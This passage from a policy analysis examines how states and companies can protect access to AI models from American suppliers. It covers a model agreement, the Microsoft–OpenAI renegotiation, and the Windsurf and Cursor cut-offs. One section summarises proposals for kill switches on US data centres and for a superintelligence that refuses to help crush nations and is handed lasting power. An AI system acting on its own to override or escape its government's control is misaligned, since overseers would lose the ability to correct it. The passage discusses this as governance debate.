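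Reciprocal supply makes a breach expensive but may not prevent it. American officials expected to spend at least $500 million replacing Turkey's F-35 parts, and they removed Turkey from the program anyway. They kept buying some Turkish parts during the transition, which spared the United States much of the disruption. A partner that wants its supplies to protect its access needs a contract that lets it stop deliveries at once.

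Shares in a developer provide weaker protection. A partner with a large stake may learn about problems early and can object to a commercial cut-off, but it can't overrule a US export restriction. If the restriction also damages the developer's business, the partner loses money on its shares as well as access to the model. Shares are more useful for benefiting from the developer's growth than for protecting against US government decisions.

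Data centres on the partner's soil would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, but the partner could use their chips to run its fallback model after a long interruption. To do this, it should ask for the right to take over the site, which infrastructure lawyers call a step-in right. It would pay rent during the takeover, which makes the clause easier for investors to accept.

### Davidson's proposals for superintelligence

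In a post for Forethought that considers a far more powerful United States, Davidson doubts that ordinary penalties would be enough. He credits the AI Futures Project with the idea of kill switches, which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

A system that let an ally destroy American data centres might deter a complete cut-off, but it would be dangerous to use. Washington would probably treat the destruction as an act of war, and an ally could hardly risk that over a slower service or a two-week suspension. The ally might also mistake a technical failure for a cut-off, or a hacker might trigger the system. Threatening to pause the electricity supply to data centres on the ally's own soil would be a weaker deterrent, but the ally could restore the power after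 a mistake.

Davidson also suggests that the United States build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it refuses to help crush other countries. It could also ensure that those countries keep equal access to frontier AI. He argues that the United States would give up little, because it could still become very rich and protect itself.

It would be hard to check that the promise would last. Inspectors might confirm how developers had trained the AI, but the United States could later retrain it, build a stronger replacement or destroy the computers it ran on. Davidson compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war. To make the promise binding, Americans would have to hand political and military power to the AI permanently, which he admits might seem insane to them.

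He also proposes smaller steps that allies could take now. They could demand to see the rules for powerful AI systems in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These steps would not stop a determined government, but they might give allies earlier warning of a change.

### A model term sheet

The following terms are for an imagined agreement between the United States, a partner government and an American developer. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

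1. **Scope.** Hospitals, banks, utilities and public bodies in the partner country may use every model the developer sells generally in the United States. This includes later models and applies to all their staff, whatever their nationality.
2. **Equal treatment.** They get the same versions, prices and release dates as comparable American customers, and the same percentage cut in a shortage.
3. **Licence.** The Commerce Department licenses remote use and the local copy on the day of signature.
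4. **Notice.** Washington gives 90 days' notice of any restriction, with written reasons. In an emergency it may suspend a model immediately for up to ten days.
5. **Disputes.** After ten days service resumes while an independent panel decides the case.
6. **Local copy.** The developer installs a model no more than six months behind its best, able to run offline, and updates it every three months. The partner may use it for two years after the agreement ends.
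7. **Security and audit.** The partner protects the copy to the developer's own standard. A neutral auditor checks the site and compares service in the two countries.
8. **Partner's deliveries.** The partner supplies agreed chipmaking materials every month and may stop if service stops for more than ten days.
9. **Compensation.** For each further day without service, the partner receives two days' fees from an account that the developer funds in advance.
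10. **Renewal.** The agreement lasts five years. Talks begin two years before it expires, and the terms continue for another year if the talks fail.

If the Commerce Department sent the same letter on Friday 12 June 2026, the developer would still obey it, and the partner would lose Fable 5 that evening. The local copy could take over within hours, but in June that would have helped only a little, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 remotely. A local copy would help much more if an order covered every American model.

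The emergency period would end on 22 June. Washington would then have to restore Fable 5, nine days earlier than it actually did, or break its promise to the partner. If it waited until 1 July, the partner would receive 18 days' fees and could withhold its deliveries in the meantime. That would compensate the partner for some of the disruption, but it would hardly deter officials who feared a serious cyberattack.

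The term sheet would not restore access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not put that model on general sale. To fix this, the partner could ask that its national cyber agency receive any restricted model as soon as a private American organisation does. Washington would resist, so the partner might have to offer stricter security or valuable testing in return.

Washington would probably also object to the ten-day limit, since its talks with Anthropic took two weeks to produce even a partial exemption. A 30-day limit, if Washington insisted on one, would have allowed the whole Fable 5 shutdown. The partner should bargain hard over the limit and make sure its fallback can last at least as long as the limit allows.

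## Negotiating as a company that depends on a larger one

A company can write most of the same protections into its supply contracts and ask a court to enforce them, whereas a state seldom has a court that can settle a dispute over access. But the supplier can sue too, and can usually afford a longer case. A state will still exist when the dispute ends, while a company may run out of money first, or a competitor may buy it.

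An AI lab's staff can also leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days. The threat helped Altman against the board, but it also gave Microsoft a fallback, because Microsoft might have been able to hire most of OpenAI's researchers directly.

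Competition law is of limited help to a small company. American courts seldom force a company to deal with a rival, and investigations take years. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so it could not review their partnership as a merger. That June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives, while negotiating with Microsoft, had discussed accusing it of anticompetitive conduct. A complaint can embarrass a supplier during talks, but it is unlikely to restore a service in time.

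### OpenAI's bargain with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI had an exclusive partnership from 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI received money and compute, while Microsoft became its only cloud supplier and got a licence to its technology. OpenAI had few other ways to pay for large models then, so it gave up little by agreeing to exclusivity.

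After launching ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI soon wanted more compute than Microsoft would build, but it needed Microsoft's consent to rent elsewhere. Microsoft let it use Oracle's data centres in June 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go to another supplier whenever Microsoft declined. OpenAI then signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. The Oracle contract was reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years. By that autumn OpenAI could keep growing without a new agreement with Microsoft.

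OpenAI also had a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), this was a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

Using the clause would have been risky, because Microsoft would probably have sued while still supplying much of OpenAI's compute. But OpenAI could benefit from the clause without using it. Suppose the licence was worth 100 to Microsoft, which saw a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI early and win in court. Microsoft should then have been willing to give up as much as 20 to remove the risk.

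Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI could not turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company without Microsoft's consent. OpenAI also faced a deadline that Microsoft did not, since the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut billions from a planned investment if the change did not happen by the end of 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft got a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud (OpenAI, 2025). The table compares those terms with the ones OpenAI (2026) published six months later.

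| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI exists | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No longer affects payments |
| Microsoft's licence to models | At risk if OpenAI declared AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| New compute | Microsoft had first refusal | OpenAI can choose | OpenAI can choose |
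| Selling OpenAI's products | Mainly through Azure | Direct access to models only on Azure, some other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same, until the panel verifies AGI | The same share to 2030, with a total cap |

In October OpenAI gave up most of the AGI clause's value. It got its restructuring and the freedom to choose suppliers, but in return for that freedom it agreed to a purchase that ties it to Azure for years.

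Microsoft still had exclusive rights to sell direct access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon gave OpenAI a way to challenge those rights. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI signed a $50 billion deal, one term of which made Amazon the only outside cloud company to offer Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," said an unnamed insider whose remark TechSpot repeats. *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI said they were building a system that worked around the contract.

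On 27 April Microsoft gave up its exclusivity with OpenAI. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026), but the total is now capped.

The Amazon deal probably helped OpenAI more in April than the AGI clause, which OpenAI had largely traded away. OpenAI had a willing buyer and seller in Amazon, while Microsoft faced a lawsuit against its own partner with an uncertain result. Microsoft could also be flexible because, as a shareholder that received a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, it would gain from whatever OpenAI sold through Amazon.

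OpenAI still depends heavily on suppliers. It had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on capital goods, which means that it rents nearly all its hardware (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Sarah Friar, its finance chief, has said that OpenAI needed to stabilise its finances before listing its shares, partly because of its compute obligations (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*).

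### What Anthropic pays for several suppliers

Anthropic avoided exclusivity. It runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of its suppliers also invest in it or compete with it.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment or planned capacity | Supplier's other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Investor, reseller, competitor |
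| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Competitor, reseller |
| Google | Up to one million chips, over a gigawatt in 2026 | Investor, reseller, competitor |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | Investor, reseller, competitor |

The Amazon and SpaceXAI figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The other two come from announcements in late 2025. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion in agreements over the coming decade, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of these agreements are conditional, and Anthropic may spend less.

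Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's total revenue averaged only $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives a figure of about $5.6 billion a month by the third quarter, and $131 billion in hand. Anthropic is therefore in no immediate danger, but it can comfortably pay what it has promised only if sales keep growing. It has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows what its customers will use.

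Using several suppliers has other costs. Engineers must adapt the same software to different chips, and the company may lose bulk discounts. Suppose a laboratory can buy all its compute from one supplier for 90 a year, or half from each of two for 106, including the extra engineering. Each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of the other. Losing half the compute would cost 40, but losing all of it would cost 300, because the laboratory's customers would leave.

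With one supplier, the expected total is 90 plus 30, or 120. With two, there is an 18 per cent chance of losing one and a 1 per cent chance of losing both, so the expected total is 106 plus 10.2, or about 116. The second supplier is worth having only because losing everything is so much worse than losing half. If losing everything cost 80, twice as much as losing half, the laboratory would do better with one. The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, but a chip shortage or a government order could affect both suppliers.

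### Windsurf and Cursor

Companies that build products on another company's model often compete with that company too, which can quickly put their access at risk. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the AI coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that compute was scarce.

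Windsurf looked for capacity from companies that resold Claude. It also let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, reportedly in part because Microsoft's licence would have covered Windsurf's technology. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another start-up, bought what remained. Anthropic, which had withdrawn direct access because of the planned sale to OpenAI, then restored it.

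Cursor, a larger coding tool, had more time. When it became partners with SpaceX in April 2026, the investor Tunguz explained that SpaceX had the computing power to train models and Cursor had the customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the two companies were already training a model together when SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI said that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. Musk had admitted in court that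 xAI, now part of SpaceX, used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

That was a serious reason, but OpenAI also had a commercial one. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned model access into a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

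Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell opened talks with OpenAI and said publicly that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). He had an interest in sounding unworried, but Cursor did also offer Claude and its own models. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts at extra cost, but this would not work for autocomplete or background agents (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026).

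Anthropic had treated Windsurf harshly, but it promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, perhaps because by then it was renting computing capacity from Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. If Anthropic had cut Cursor off, SpaceX could have made that relationship difficult.

OpenAI did not cut Cursor off either. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement gave its models and their outputs stronger protection, but the companies did not publish the details or the price.

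Cursor therefore ended up with newer models than OpenAI had been willing to give it in August. Nobody has explained why. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity. If either guess is right, Cursor benefited from having a larger owner, even though that owner had caused the dispute.

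### Cohere and its government's support

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells models to businesses and governments. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for compute in a new data centre in Canada. CoreWeave, an American company, would run the centre.

The money was worth about US$170 million, slightly more than Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models, pays SpaceXAI each month for computing capacity. Reflection's contract costs $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). But after the first three months, either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Reflection can count on only about $450 million worth of that capacity at any time.

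Canada's support clearly lowered Cohere's costs and helped bring a data centre to Canada. It is less clear whether Cohere got better terms from CoreWeave, because the price, the notice period and its priority in a shortage are not public. The support is too small to suggest much influence over CoreWeave, which had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. Cohere gets more protection from needing less compute, having released a model in 2025 that customers could run on two processors, and from selling through several clouds.

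A government could help more by guaranteeing a laboratory's payments for several years. The supplier could then offer a long contract without worrying that a small customer would go bankrupt. The government could also make permits for a new data centre conditional on reserving some capacity for local companies at a published price.

### A procedure for a dependent company

The company should first rank its dependencies. For each one, it can multiply the daily loss by the number of days it would go without supply, which is the time it needs to find a replacement minus the notice it gets of a cutoff. The figures below are for an invented coding start-up with $10 million in the bank.

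| Supply | Loss per day | Days to replace | Days of notice | Total loss | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | $200,000 | 20 | 5 | $3 million | 30% |
| Cloud | $500,000 | 120 | 90 | $15 million | 5% |
| Second model | $50,000 | 10 | 30 | None | 30% |

The main model has the higher expected loss, at $900,000 a year compared with $750,000 for the cloud. But the start-up should deal with the cloud first, because losing it would bankrupt the company. Another 30 days' notice, or a replacement the company could set up in 90 days, would remove that danger.

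The company should also keep its ability to switch suppliers. It can send a small share of its traffic to a second model every day, so that its engineers know the replacement works. It should keep its customers' data and its own test results in a form that any supplier's model can use. If the company might be sold, it should ask for a long notice period after a change of owner, with access to new models until the period ends. In August, Cursor had the long notice period but not the access to new models. Windsurf's experience suggests that the clause should also forbid a cut-off based on rumours of a sale.

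A company should agree to exclusivity only in return for guaranteed supply. For example, it could promise to buy all its compute from one supplier as long as the supplier delivers each order within 60 days. If the supplier misses that deadline, the company may buy that order elsewhere. For years, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to do this. Their April 2026 agreement includes a narrower exception that covers sales. OpenAI need not launch a product first on Azure if Microsoft cannot support it and chooses not to.

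Last, the company should renegotiate when the partner most needs the relationship, which may be before the partner lists its shares, while it has unsold capacity, or after it has built its own products on the company's technology. The company should avoid negotiating under its own deadlines, such as the end of a funding round. OpenAI had a deadline in October 2025 and made large concessions for part of its freedom. In April 2026, with a large alternative and no comparable deadline, it got the rest for much less.

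### Which lessons apply to states

States can use most of this procedure. They too should refuse exclusivity unless the supplier guarantees delivery, and bargain when the supplier needs something from them, as when the United States needed Britain's uranium in 1947.

Dependent companies and dependent states differ most in their alternatives. OpenAI could turn from Microsoft to Amazon and stay under the same legal system. A state that wants to escape US control can't do so by switching between two American companies, and it may lose an alliance if it turns to China. States also can't sell shares in themselves. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gave it a reason to accept an agreement that helped OpenAI work with a rival, but the US government gains nothing so direct when an ally buys elsewhere.

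A state has some advantages over a company. It can pass laws, require export licences and raise taxes, and no rival can buy it. It can also survive a long interruption that would bankrupt a start-up, so it can refuse terms that Windsurf or Reflection might have to accept.

A ministry can get some of the protection companies have if it buys AI under an ordinary commercial contract that sends disputes to a court or arbitrator it trusts. The contract would protect the ministry better if the supplier cut off access for commercial reasons than if a government ordered the cut-off.
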